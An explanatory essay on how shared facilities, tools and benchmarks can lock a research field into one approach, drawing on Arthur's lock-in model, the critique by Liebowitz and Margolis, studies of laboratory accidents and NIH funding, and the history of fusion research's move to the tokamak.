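# How shared facilities, tools and benchmarks can lock a research community into one approach

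## What does it mean for a research field to be locked in?

A research field is locked in when it stays with one approach because leaving is hard for each of its members, even if the field as a whole would do better by moving. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain why people sometimes keep using a technology after a better one appears. It also applies to science because scientists share expensive facilities and tools. Particle physicists share accelerators, fusion researchers share a few very large machines, and AI researchers share software, trained models and tests. Sharing makes work cheaper and lets one group check another's results, but it also gives every newcomer a reason to adopt the approach others already use.

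This matters now in fields such as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers already rely on common tools. Many work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network, and many use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems or methods.

Path dependence means that today's options depend on the order of earlier choices, some of them accidental. A common cause is increasing returns, where an approach becomes more rewarding to join as more people use it, because the tools improve, training gets easier and there are more colleagues to ask. A switching cost is the time, money and skill that a researcher loses by moving to another approach. Much of this loss comes from specialised capital, meaning equipment, materials, code or data made for one line of research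 and of little use in another.

When most researchers in a field use the same approach, the field may be locked in, or it may have converged, meaning that researchers agree on the approach because the evidence favours it. The fact that fusion research settled on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, is compatible with either explanation. Some machine learning researchers suspect that their field's favourite methods won a "hardware lottery" by suiting the chips that happened to be on sale.

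### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The standard model of lock-in comes from the Stanford economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published the version that later writers usually cite, Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

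Adopters arrive one at a time. Each has an old machine that has just worn out, so waiting is impossible, and each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B, and they arrive in random order. The payoff has two parts:

payoff from A = private preference for A + (bonus per adopter × number who have already chosen A)

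The payoff from B has the same form. The bonus stands for the gains that come with use, such as more reliable designs and accumulated experience.

Suppose that each person choosing between technologies A and B values the one they prefer at 2 more than the other, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. A lead of 20 adopters is then worth as much as a person's own preference (2 ÷ 0.1 = 20). As long as neither technology leads by more than 20, everyone follows their own preference, and the lead goes up or down by one at random with each arrival. Once A leads by 21, its extra bonus is 2.1, so even people who prefer B choose A. Their choices lengthen the lead, so everyone who comes later also chooses A.

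A coin-tossing game with a limit on each side must end, so every new adopter eventually chooses the same technology. With these numbers, that takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared, a standard result for such games), and A and B are equally likely to win. If B's supporters have a preference gap of only 1, they switch to A as soon as it leads by more than 10, and A wins about two times in three.

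Arthur concluded that even an observer who knows everyone's preferences and every payoff cannot predict which technology will win, because the outcome depends on who happened to adopt first. The winner may be the worse of the two. Once a technology has locked in, small subsidies or taxes do nothing, because the gap in payoffs keeps widening. These conclusions do not hold where returns diminish, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites. Adopters then move towards whichever option is behind, and the two split the market. Both technologies can also survive if the gains from use eventually level off, at different points for A and B. A research tool that stops improving after its first few hundred users may therefore lock in its field much less firmly than one that keeps improving.

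It does not follow from the model that the winning path is a bad one. In the example with equal bonuses, B's supporters lose 2 each when A wins, and A's supporters would have lost 2 each had B won. For the field as a whole to lose, the rejected technology must be one that would have improved faster with use. Arthur's 1989 article has an example of this, which two of his critics, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, reproduce. Some of its figures are these:

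| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter chooses A because it returns 10 and B returns 4. Each later adopter has even more reason to choose A. The two would return the same with thirty adopters each, and with a hundred each B would return 34 and A 20, but B never gets that far because nobody wants to accept 4. The adopters are all alike, so A wins every time and luck plays no part.

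Arthur thought that in practice lock-in most often happens in another way. People adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time those reasons lapse, users and their other equipment have adapted to it. His examples were the programming language FORTRAN, the American colour television system and the narrow gauge of British railways. By the arithmetic above, if A has 50 adopters and B has none when conditions change, A's lead is worth 5, so newcomers who now find B better by 2 still choose A.

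### One researcher's choice

Adopters in Arthur's model choose only once, but scientists can change course, so the difficulty of switching also matters. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from a study.

Suppose a researcher who stays with the current approach produces 1 unit of results a year. Switching to a better approach means two years of retraining and rebuilding with no results, and then 1.5 units a year. Over T years, staying yields T units and switching yields 1.5 × (T − 2), so switching yields more only after six years. On a four-year grant, staying yields 4 units and switching yields 3, so the researcher sensibly stays. Over twenty years, staying yields 20 and switching yields 27. A field of a hundred such researchers with twenty years ahead of it should therefore switch, and it gives up 700 units if it does not. But if each researcher plans around a four-year grant,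 they may all stay with the current approach even though they agree that the new one is better.

Longer grants would solve that problem, but they would not help if reaching 1.5 a year depends on others switching too, as it often will when the new approach needs shared code and reviewers who understand the work. Suppose that a researcher who switches alone reaches only 0.9 a year. That researcher would never come out ahead, while a group that switches together still would after six years. This is another form of Arthur's bonus per adopter, and the remedy is some way for researchers to move as a group.

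### How light water came to dominate nuclear power

Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) is the best-known attempt to find Arthur's mechanism in a large, science-based technology. Most of the world's power reactors use light water, which is ordinary water, to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Designs using gas or heavy water were also available. Cowan wrote that light water dominated the market despite its reputation as the inferior choice.

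Cowan's explanation is that light water had a head start. The US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines, which was a different problem from building the cheapest or safest power station. When a civilian market for nuclear power opened, engineers had far more experience with light water than with any other technology, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. The case therefore combines an early choice, made for reasons that had little to do with the later use, with a technology that improved as more people built it.

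Later writers have largely accepted that factors mostly outside the technology drove the choice of light water. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, which shares this view, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The article relies on Cowan for its judgement about the choice, however, so it is not independent confirmation. The claim that light water was inferior is harder to establish, because its rivals never received the same development and any comparison depends on a guess about how good they would have become with it.

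### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

The most persistent criticism of the idea of lock-in comes from the economists Liebowitz and Margolis. Their 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that writers on the subject were combining three claims of very different strength. In first-degree path dependence, a choice has lasting effects but no better one was available, as when a firm installs a power system that shapes its plant for decades. In the second degree, people choose sensibly given what they know and later learn that another path would have been better. The third degree is a "remediable" error, where a better path was known or knowable and could feasibly have been reached, but people did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that the first two kinds are everywhere, but said that nobody had convincingly documented a remediable error that market activity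 kept going.

Liebowitz and Margolis start their theoretical argument from Arthur's table. Everyone ends up with A only if adopters cannot foresee how many others will follow, because buyers who expect a hundred others to follow can see that B has the higher payoff. Yet somebody must know that B is better, or there is no error to remedy, and that person can profit from the knowledge. The owner of B, for example, can cut the price for early adopters and recover the money from later ones. They add that the two payoff curves have to cross, with the technology that starts out worse gaining more from each new user, and they see no general reason why rivals should differ in this way.

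Liebowitz and Margolis examined the standard examples of lock-in, including the QWERTY keyboard. The historian Paul David had made QWERTY famous in 1985 as an inferior layout that typists could not abandon, because few machines had the rival Dvorak layout and few typists were trained on it. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most claims of Dvorak's superiority to the writings of its inventor, August Dvorak. He had also supervised, as a lieutenant commander, the US Navy study that seemed to prove the layout was better. Other tests found little or no advantage.

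Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the usual story about video recorders has the facts backwards. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, and RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the United States only in the summer of 1977. VHS cassettes were larger and recorded for longer. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Buyers had left the early leader within a few years. Even Britain's small railway wagons, which Arthur had brought up by citing a sarcastic remark by the economist Thorstein Veblen, may have suited British conditions. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a 1997 study by Van Vleck that found the small coal wagon was an efficient response to those conditions.

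In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) argued that the sceptics reason in a circle, since they treat the absence of a profitable private correction as proof that nothing needs correcting. What benefits one actor, given what everyone else is already doing, can differ from what would benefit them all. He also objected to where the sceptics place the burden of proof. They demand a measurement of the loss from a wrong turn, which requires a model of how history would otherwise have gone, but they have not built such a model to show that the loss is small. To establish path dependence, David held, a historian need only show that several distinct and stable paths were open at some point, and that the choice among them came from either an unintended result of many separate decisions or a deliberate decision that gave little weight to the consequences now at issue. A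 claim of market failure also requires showing that increasing returns kept separate actors from finding the better path.

For research fields, theory favours the possibility of lock-in, while the evidence leans the other way. The correction that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on needs an owner who can collect the gains from a better path. No one owns a line of research in that sense, and a scientist who pioneers a new approach cannot charge those who follow. Liebowitz and Margolis say that "in nonmarket contexts less is known", and are less confident there that people will avoid lock-in. They also discuss a 1991 model of Cowan's that resembles the situation of a science, in which nobody knows how good each technology is. Each trial improves the technology tried and reduces the uncertainty about it, so people keep trying what they have tried before and may never learn that the alternative was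 better. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that this is, in principle, a remediable error, because a planner who valued the experiments for everyone's sake would run more of them. A funding agency can act roughly as that planner.

Their demand for evidence is still valid. Anyone who says that a field is harmfully locked in has to name the better alternative, and support for it should come from people with no stake in it. The gain from moving must exceed the full cost, including the cost of organising the move, and the move must be feasible. A field also shouldn't be blamed for missing what nobody could have known. By this standard, Cowan's account is strong on how light water reactors got ahead but much weaker on what the world lost as a result.

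### Four questions for a research field

Anyone who suspects lock-in in a particular field can put these arguments to work by asking four questions.

1. Was the early choice partly accidental, or made for reasons that have lapsed? The Navy's submarines are an example. If people chose the approach on evidence that still holds, the likelier explanation is convergence.

2. Does leaving alone cost each member more than it returns? The answer depends on how long retraining takes, how much of the equipment and code is useless elsewhere, how long grants and jobs last, and whether a lone mover would find colleagues and tools. If individuals can leave cheaply and still choose to stay, they probably think that the approach is the best one available.

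3. Is there a credible better alternative? This is where the keyboard story failed. Without an alternative, a field may be on a path that it entered by accident and still have nowhere better to go. The hard cases are those in which the alternative looks weak because few people have worked on it, and there the most that anyone can show is that a larger trial would be worth its cost.

4. Does contrary evidence fail to move people and money? Every field has some switching costs, and most absorb them when the results are bad enough. Buyers of video recorders did. The things to look at are what researchers publish, what funders pay for and what newcomers learn in the years after a serious disappointment. If those shift, the field was never locked in, however uniform it looked beforehand.

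## How strongly do equipment and materials hold scientists to one line of work?

The difficulty of leaving a line of research is not easy to measure because scientists choose when to leave. Those who change topic may have had little invested in the old one or may have run out of ideas for it, so comparing them with colleagues who stayed reveals little about what kept those colleagues there. Economists have found better evidence in events that scientists did not choose, including laboratory fires, wartime bombing, political purges and a quirk in how a funding agency awards grants.

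### What laboratory accidents destroyed

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, followed scientists whose laboratories had suffered fires, floods, explosions, equipment failures or attacks by animal-rights activists. Baruffaldi and Gaessler found 296 incidents in newspapers, safety reports and other records, then dropped those that did trivial damage, those that the scientists' own carelessness might have caused, and those in which researchers died or were seriously injured. They also emailed about 16,000 scientists to learn who had lost what, and received 1,475 replies. The final sample had 102 incidents between 1980 and 2012, which damaged the laboratories of 244 lab heads.

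In this study, generic capital means laboratory space and anything a supplier sells, such as incubators. Specialised capital means only what the scientists had made for their own research, such as home-built instruments, engineered animals or collections of samples. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz in January 2002 shows the difference. The university put the damage at four million dollars, but one of the scientists was most concerned about genetic strains that represented 14 years of work and might take another 14 to recreate. About 40% of the laboratories in the study lost only generic capital, fewer than 10% lost only specialised capital, and the rest lost both.

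Baruffaldi and Gaessler matched each affected lab head with a scientist in the same research area who worked at a different but similarly ranked institution and had never written a paper with the lab head. The two had begun publishing at about the same time and had published about as much, both overall and in the two years before the accident. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also checked online CVs to make sure the two held comparable posts. In the ten years before the accidents, the affected lab heads published an average of 3.83 papers a year and their counterparts 3.75.

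After the accidents, the affected lab heads published about 16% fewer papers than their counterparts, or 18% fewer when each paper is weighted by the standing of its journal. They had not caught up after fifteen years. The drop was about twice as large for the most cited papers as for the less cited half.

Several details suggest that the cause was the lost equipment rather than the shock or disruption. Colleagues in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage did not fall behind, and neither did lab heads with losses under $100,000. The affected scientists published fewer papers as last author, usually the person who supplies the laboratory, but about as many as first author, the person who did most of the work. Scientists who had lost heart would probably have published fewer of both.

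What the scientists lost and the age of their laboratory both mattered a great deal. Baruffaldi and Gaessler counted a laboratory's age from the year its head joined the institution. Below, "newer" laboratories are those under the median age and "older" ones are those over it.

| Group | Change in output, weighted by journal | Change in share of new keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Lost only generic capital | about −6%, not distinguishable from zero | −1 point |
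| Lost some specialised capital | about −24% | +5 points |
| Newer laboratory | about −26% | −1 point |
| Older laboratory | about −12% | +5 points |

The last column measures changed direction as the share of a scientist's keywords in a given year that had never appeared on that scientist's earlier papers. Publication databases attach these keywords to each paper from a standard list, mostly to describe its topic. Lab heads who lost specialised capital in a newer laboratory did worst, with output down by about 33%. Those who lost it in an older laboratory shifted direction most and recovered only partly, ending with output down by about 16%.

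The overall fall in output is the firmest finding, because accidents strike more or less at random among comparable scientists. The differences between groups are weaker evidence, because specialised capital and old laboratories were not assigned at random. Baruffaldi and Gaessler acknowledge that heads of older laboratories may have recovered because they had more money, seniority or collaborators. The keyword measure is also noisy. In a typical year before the accidents, 3.8 of a lab head's 4.3 keywords were already new to them, so a five-point rise is modest, and it only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance.

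### Why staying can be the sensible choice

Baruffaldi and Gaessler explain these patterns with a model in which a scientist spends some years building specialised capital and then uses it to produce results. In a simplified version, generic equipment never wears out, each year of full-time building adds one unit of specialised capital, and each year of research yields results equal to the number of units multiplied by the productivity of the topic.

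Suppose a scientist has ten units of equipment and materials and twenty years left to work. On the present topic, the best plan is to build for five more years, reach fifteen units, and then produce results for fifteen years, for a total output of 15 × 15 = 225. On a new topic the ten units are useless, so the best plan is to build for ten years and produce for ten, which gives 100. The new topic must therefore be at least 2.25 times as productive for switching to be worthwhile. If a fire destroys half the stock, this threshold falls to about 1.6, and if it destroys everything, switching to any more productive topic is worthwhile. With only ten years left and the stock intact, the new topic would have to be four times as productive.

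In this model, a scientist who stays also produces more science in total than they would by moving, so the attachment does no harm by itself, which makes it what Liebowitz and Margolis call first-degree path dependence. The accidents fit that reading. If many scientists had been stuck on poor topics, losing their materials should have left them better off, at least after a few years, but on average it did not. Some individuals did benefit, including one lab head who said in the survey that a new career direction, begun at 59 or later, had proved "vastly rewarding".

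Lab heads in the oldest third of laboratories who had lost only off-the-shelf equipment did come out ahead, with their output rising by more than half. The likely reason is that insurers and universities replaced old machines with new ones, so the gain came from modern equipment rather than from leaving an old topic.

However, counts of papers and citations cannot show whether a topic that few people work on would have been more useful to everyone else, and that lost benefit is what matters when a whole field is locked in.

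### Do skills bind more than machines?

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that lost equipment has lasting effects. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10% of the scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted. Losing 10% of the physical capital cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the decline did not persist. Dismissing star scientists did by far the most damage, because stars attract other successful scientists.

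Baruffaldi and Gaessler reconcile the two results by noting that Waldinger measured departments, while they followed individuals. A department can rebuild its laboratories and hire new people, so it may recover even if the scientists who lost their life's work never do. Much of what the bombs destroyed was probably also generic, and the two studies have consistent findings on that kind of loss. The comparison between staff and building losses is also of limited use here, because losing 10% of staff and losing 10% of buildings are different kinds of damage, and laboratories in the 1940s depended less on costly equipment than many do now.

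Waldinger's result shows that people are harder to replace than buildings. The accidents are more direct evidence of whether skills keep people on one topic, because a fire destroys equipment but not training. Scientists who lost specialised capital shifted their keywords by only about five points, and those in newer laboratories barely changed direction, although they lost the most output. Most of what kept them on their topics must therefore have survived the fire. Expertise is the most obvious explanation, but reputation, contacts and interest may also have mattered, and the study cannot separate these. Skills and equipment are also hard to distinguish, because the genetic strains lost at Santa Cruz were largely the accumulated work of the people who had developed them.

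Influential people may also hold a field to one approach. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) looked at how many researchers entered the subfields of 452 academic life scientists who had died. They argue that a star scientist's close collaborators can steer editors' goodwill and funding towards insiders, and that a change of leadership lets in fresh ideas. If so, equipment is only one of the obstacles facing a newcomer with a different approach.

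### When the supply of mice failed

Unlike the scientists in the accident study, who lost things they had made themselves, many biologists depend on materials they buy. In the late 1980s the Jackson Laboratory in Bar Harbor, Maine, bred standard strains of mice for biomedical research and sold 40,000 a week to 11,200 laboratories around the world, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Global Crisis Over Shortage of Mice*. On May 10, 1989, fire swept through part of its breeding building, and about 400,000 mice died. Each of the 15 rooms in the building's two wings held at least 8,000 breeding pairs and their young, according to Mathewson's *Debris Cleared, Jackson Begins Recovery From Fire*.

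*Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) used the laboratory's private records to identify which scientists had depended on which mouse strains. North American scientists who lost their supply published fewer papers, but the fall was much smaller once papers were weighted by quality. These scientists were also more likely to start work unrelated to their earlier research. American scientists as a group continued to use the affected strains less after the shortage ended.

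That last finding is the clearest case of path dependence in these studies, because a temporary shortage had a permanent effect. If the strains had been far better for the purpose than the alternatives, scientists would presumably have gone back to them. It seems likelier that much of the earlier use came from habit and easy supply, and that other materials or topics served about as well. If so, the strains' hold on scientists was weak, since a passing shortage broke it and scientists kept most of their impact. However, *Fire and Mice* is a conference paper, and its results carry less weight than those of the later accident study.

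### What it costs to pay for a change of direction

Funders can try using money to persuade reluctant scientists to change topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research, often sets aside about $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow subject such as childhood brain tumours. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic.

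In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) measured how close scientists' past papers were to the stated subject of each funding competition, then compared how much that closeness and the money on offer affected who applied. Closeness had a much larger effect. Scientists were more likely to apply when more money was on offer, but being among the closest 1% to the subject had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). From these choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change their work by 30%, a size of change that is common in his data. The NIH usually sets aside less than that for an entire competition.

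The $4 million figure comes from a model of behaviour, not from an experiment that offered scientists that sum. The estimate also changed between versions of the work. An early draft, whose abstract Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprinted, said that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers described as small, would take four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The abstract of the published article, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no figure and says only that even a small change takes "a substantial amount of funding". The finding that switching is expensive looks robust, but any particular price is uncertain. The estimates also cover every reason for not moving, from equipment to taste, and Myers points first to the long and specialised training of biomedical scientists.

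In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers also compared winning and losing applicants for NIH grants. Panels organised by scientific subject judge the applications, which then compete for money within institutes organised by disease, so two equally good proposals can have different chances depending on the institute's budget. Among applicants with equally good proposals, the winners published more than the losers and moved closer to the subject the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

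The effect of grants faded, whereas lab heads in older laboratories changed direction for good after accidents. The arithmetic above suggests a reason. A grant makes a new topic more rewarding for a few years, but the scientist keeps the old materials and can still gain by returning to them when the money ends, whereas a fire destroys them. This is only a conjecture because the studies' samples differ so much, but it would mean that short grants more often lead scientists to work on a topic temporarily than to move to it for good. Myers knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists refocus their laboratories.

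According to the abstract of Kyle Myers's "The Elasticity of Science", the extra cost of targeted research may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue grants for it. The paper does not conclude that scientists are working on the wrong topics.

### Shared tools that make it easier to move

Some tools open up research instead of holding scientists back. Baruffaldi and Gaessler note that specialised instruments can become standard products that many scientists use. They also review several cases where access to shared materials mattered. Furman and Stern found that biological resource centres, which store and distribute research materials, make follow-on studies easier. Murray and colleagues studied genetically engineered mice, and Teodoridis studied motion-sensing technology. Both studies found that the cost of such tools can affect how a research field develops and who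 works together in it.

The simplified model shows when a shared tool should widen or narrow a field. Suppose there are two topics, A and B, and someone releases a free tool worth eight units of specialised capital. Everyone has twenty years left to work. The table gives illustrative figures for how many times more productive B must be than A for B to be the better choice.

| | No shared tool | Tool works only for A | Tool works for A and B |
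|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with no stock | 1 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Scientist with ten units in A | 2.25 | 3.61 | 1.84 |

A tool that works only for A makes A easier to enter, so a newcomer who would otherwise pick the better topic now chooses B only if it is almost twice as good as A. Putting the same eight units into a tool that works for both topics does not distort the newcomer's choice. It also makes it easier for the established scientist to leave A, because they no longer have to start from nothing on B.

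Whether a tool narrows or widens research therefore depends on its range of uses. Price determines how many people the tool reaches, so cutting the price of a tool that works for only one topic draws more people into that topic. A low price alone therefore doesn't show that a tool widens research. Openness can change the range of uses. If scientists can take a tool apart and adapt it, some will make it work for B, which moves everyone from the middle column of the table to the last. Scientists who share a tool they built give up a private advantage, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler argue that schemes to promote sharing must compensate them for that.

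A field's direction depends most on its newcomers. The lab heads in the accident study had been publishing for about 22 years on average, and people at that stage have good reason to stay in their line of work. A field can still change direction as they retire if new researchers are free to start in a different one. A shared tool that works for only one approach removes some of that freedom, because it gives people with no investment of their own a reason to start with the approach everyone else already uses.

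## Why did fusion research settle on the tokamak?

Fusion is an extreme case of the specialised capital problem, because a single machine can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and serve only one approach. Researchers want to release energy by merging light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to reach more than 100 million °C before enough of them merge. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into electrons and nuclei, and no solid container can hold it. A magnetic field can hold it, because the plasma's charged particles spiral along the field lines and cannot easily cross them.

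Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began fusion research in secret. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) recounts how in 1958 they declassified their work on four magnetic devices: the pinch, the tokamak, the stellarator and the magnetic mirror. The pinch, which uses a plasma's own electric current to squeeze it, disappointed early because the plasma kept breaking up. The tokamak became the standard machine in the 1970s. The largest one, ITER, is under construction in southern France, with 35 countries taking part.

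### How each machine holds a plasma

A magnetic mirror is a straight tube surrounded by magnetic coils. The field is even along the middle and much stronger at the ends. A particle that spirals into the stronger field slows down along the tube and usually turns back, but one travelling almost straight along the tube escapes. If the field is four times as strong at the ends as in the middle, particles moving within 30 degrees of the tube's axis escape, which is about 13% of them when all directions are equally common. Collisions keep knocking more particles into that range, so the tube always leaks. The later tandem mirror has a smaller mirror at each end, where a voltage builds up and pushes escaping particles back.

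Bending the tube into a ring removes the ends, but the coils then sit closer together on the inside of the ring than on the outside. This makes the field stronger on the inside, which causes the particles to drift up or down until they hit the wall. The drift cancels out if the field lines twist as they go round, because each particle then spends time in both the upper and lower halves of the ring.

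In a tokamak, a large electric current through the plasma produces the twist in the magnetic field. This lets the machine have a simple, symmetrical shape, and the current also heats the plasma. However, the transformer that usually drives the current works only in pulses. The current can also collapse suddenly. Physicists call this a disruption, and in a large machine it can damage the walls.

In a stellarator, coils outside the plasma supply the twist, so the plasma needs no large current. A stellarator can in principle run continuously and avoid these disruptions. But the coils have complicated shapes, and a poorly chosen shape lets particles leak out.

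### The Soviet result and how rivals checked it

The tokamak was almost passed over for the stellarator in 1958, but advice from two theorists helped it survive. Lyman Spitzer of Princeton had invented the stellarator, which drew the most attention at that year's Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. Igor Kurchatov, who headed the main Soviet fusion laboratory, pressed his colleague Yavlinskii to build one instead of T-3, a new tokamak. According to Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, Yavlinskii asked the two theorists, one of them Shafranov, to compare the machines. They replied that a tokamak had a wider plasma than a stellarator of equal length, so the walls would disturb it less. They also said that a machine with a larger current had the advantage, because nobody yet had another way to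 heat the plasma.

By 1965 Lev Artsimovich, who led Soviet fusion research, was reporting that tokamaks held their plasma almost ten times longer than the Bohm limit, a pessimistic rule for how fast plasmas leak that stellarator plasmas seemed to obey. Spitzer did not accept the result as proof that tokamaks had exceeded the limit.

In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk in Siberia, Artsimovich announced that T-3 and a smaller tokamak had reached more than 10 million degrees and held the plasma for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second. The Princeton stellarator had never exceeded one million degrees or held its plasma for more than one thousandth of a second, according to ITER's *August 1968*. Mel Gottlieb, the director of the Princeton laboratory, told Artsimovich that the results were impossible and that the Soviet instruments must have picked up a few unusually fast electrons.

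Artsimovich then invited a British team from the Culham laboratory to measure the temperature on T-3, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. The team brought five tonnes of equipment and used Thomson scattering. They fired a laser into the plasma and measured how far the scattered light had spread in wavelength, which depends on how fast the electrons are moving. By early August 1969 they had aimed the laser into 88 plasma shots, and most of the readings were around 10 million degrees, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reported temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, or about 1 to 12 million °C. These values agreed with those from other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

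Princeton immediately decided to turn its stellarator, Model C, into a tokamak. *Princeton's Symmetrical Tokamak from Proposal to Plasma in 8 Months* (Bushnell, Grove and Joyce, 1971) describes how engineers rebuilt the racetrack-shaped machine as a circle. The converted machine soon matched T-3's performance. Shafranov and colleagues record that from 1970 several American and European laboratories closed their other lines of magnetic fusion research.

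This episode is the best evidence that fusion researchers converged on the tokamak for good reasons. The Soviet plasma was about ten times hotter than its closest rival's, sceptics checked the temperature with a better instrument, and Princeton, the American laboratory with the most invested in stellarators, changed course within a year. Switching was also easy in 1969, because Princeton could reuse much of its machine and no laboratory had yet built a reactor-sized device.

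### An oil crisis and a mirror machine that never ran

American spending on magnetic fusion rose from about $30 million a year in 1970 to more than $300 million by 1980. Robert Conn, who later chaired the government's fusion advisory committee, attributes the rise to the 1973 oil crisis rather than to any laboratory result. He recalls in *Reflections on Fusion's History and Implications for Fusion's Future* (1999) that officials wanted to know what fusion could deliver and when. At a meeting in the last week of 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission told laboratory leaders to propose a machine, costing no more than $100 million, that would demonstrate fusion's potential.

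Oak Ridge National Laboratory had studied a tokamak that would reach ignition, the point at which a plasma keeps itself hot without outside heating. That machine would have cost far more than the budget limit and gone well beyond existing data. Princeton proposed a smaller tokamak meant only to break even, producing as much fusion power as its heaters put in. The commission chose Princeton's plan, which became the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) and eventually cost more than $300 million. A tight budget and an impatient sponsor had favoured the less ambitious proposal.

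Magnetic mirrors, a rival to the tokamak, still received funding. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had worked on mirrors since the 1950s, and in 1977 it began building a large one. After a smaller tandem mirror did well, Livermore redesigned the large machine as a tandem called MFTF-B, with a vacuum vessel 58 metres long and the world's largest set of superconducting magnets. It cost $372 million according to Livermore's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*, or $246 million according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*.

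About 300 people attended the dedication of the Mirror Fusion Test Facility on 21 February 1986. The Department of Energy shut it down before it ran any experiments, either the same day (Beautiful Public Data, *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*) or the next day (LastTechAge, *The MFTF-B story*, 2013).

People who were close to the programme disagree about why. Conn says that the budget could not cover the running costs of both MFTF-B and TFTR, and that existing tandem mirrors had fallen short while tokamaks kept doing well. A physicist who worked on tokamaks at the time, writing on LastTechAge, says that a performance contest between the two "never happened" and blames the Reagan administration's energy cuts. In a comment under his article, William Labiak, who says that he worked on MFTF-B from 1977 to 1986, called the machine an engineering triumph with scientific problems. According to Labiak,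 Livermore had used a smaller machine to test the design's method for holding electrons and ions, and the plasma leaked out too fast.

These recollections come from people with a stake in the matter, and Labiak's is only a blog comment. But his account fits Conn's, and together they suggest that mirrors were doing badly before the money ran short. Closing MFTF-B may still have been a mistake, because the government had already paid for the machine and the only way to learn whether the leak would persist at full size was to run it.

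Livermore's fusion scientists moved on to tokamak experiments in San Diego and Princeton. Three years after the closure, engineers removed magnets worth $11 million from MFTF-B to test superconducting materials for ITER. The magnets' value was about 3% of the machine's total cost, by Livermore's figure.

### The formula that makes the next tokamak predictable

Tokamaks worked better than theory could explain. *Suspending failure* (Alexander, 2022), an anthropologist's study of ITER's staff, quotes a physicist there as saying that nobody has a validated model that predicts a tokamak's performance from basic physics. Designers instead fit a formula to measurements from existing tokamaks and use it to estimate how the next one will perform.

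The quantity that matters most is the energy confinement time, which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the power leaking out of it. A plasma that holds 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts has a confinement time of three seconds. The standard formula for large tokamaks goes by the name IPB98(y,2), after the *ITER Physics Basis*, a technical summary of the field. It applies to "H-mode", a state of improved confinement that most large tokamaks use:

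confinement time in seconds = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × P^−0.69 × n^0.41 × M^0.19 × R^1.97 × ε^0.58 × κ^0.78

| Term | Meaning | Effect of doubling it | ITER's design value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Current in the plasma, in millions of amperes | × 1.9 | 15 |
| B | Magnetic field around the ring, in teslas | × 1.1 | 5.3 |
| P | Power leaving the plasma, in megawatts | × 0.6 | 87 |
| n | Density, in units of 10¹⁹ electrons per cubic metre | × 1.3 | 10.1 |
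| M | Average mass of the fuel nuclei, with hydrogen as 1 | × 1.1 | 2.5 |
| R | Major radius, from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma, in metres | × 3.9 | 6.2 |
| ε | The plasma's own radius divided by R | × 1.5 | 0.32 |
| κ | Height of the plasma's cross-section divided by its width | × 1.7 | 1.7 |

With ITER's values, the formula gives a confinement time of about 3.6 seconds. Size has by far the largest effect. Doubling the major radius with everything else fixed multiplies confinement time by 2^1.97, or about 3.9.

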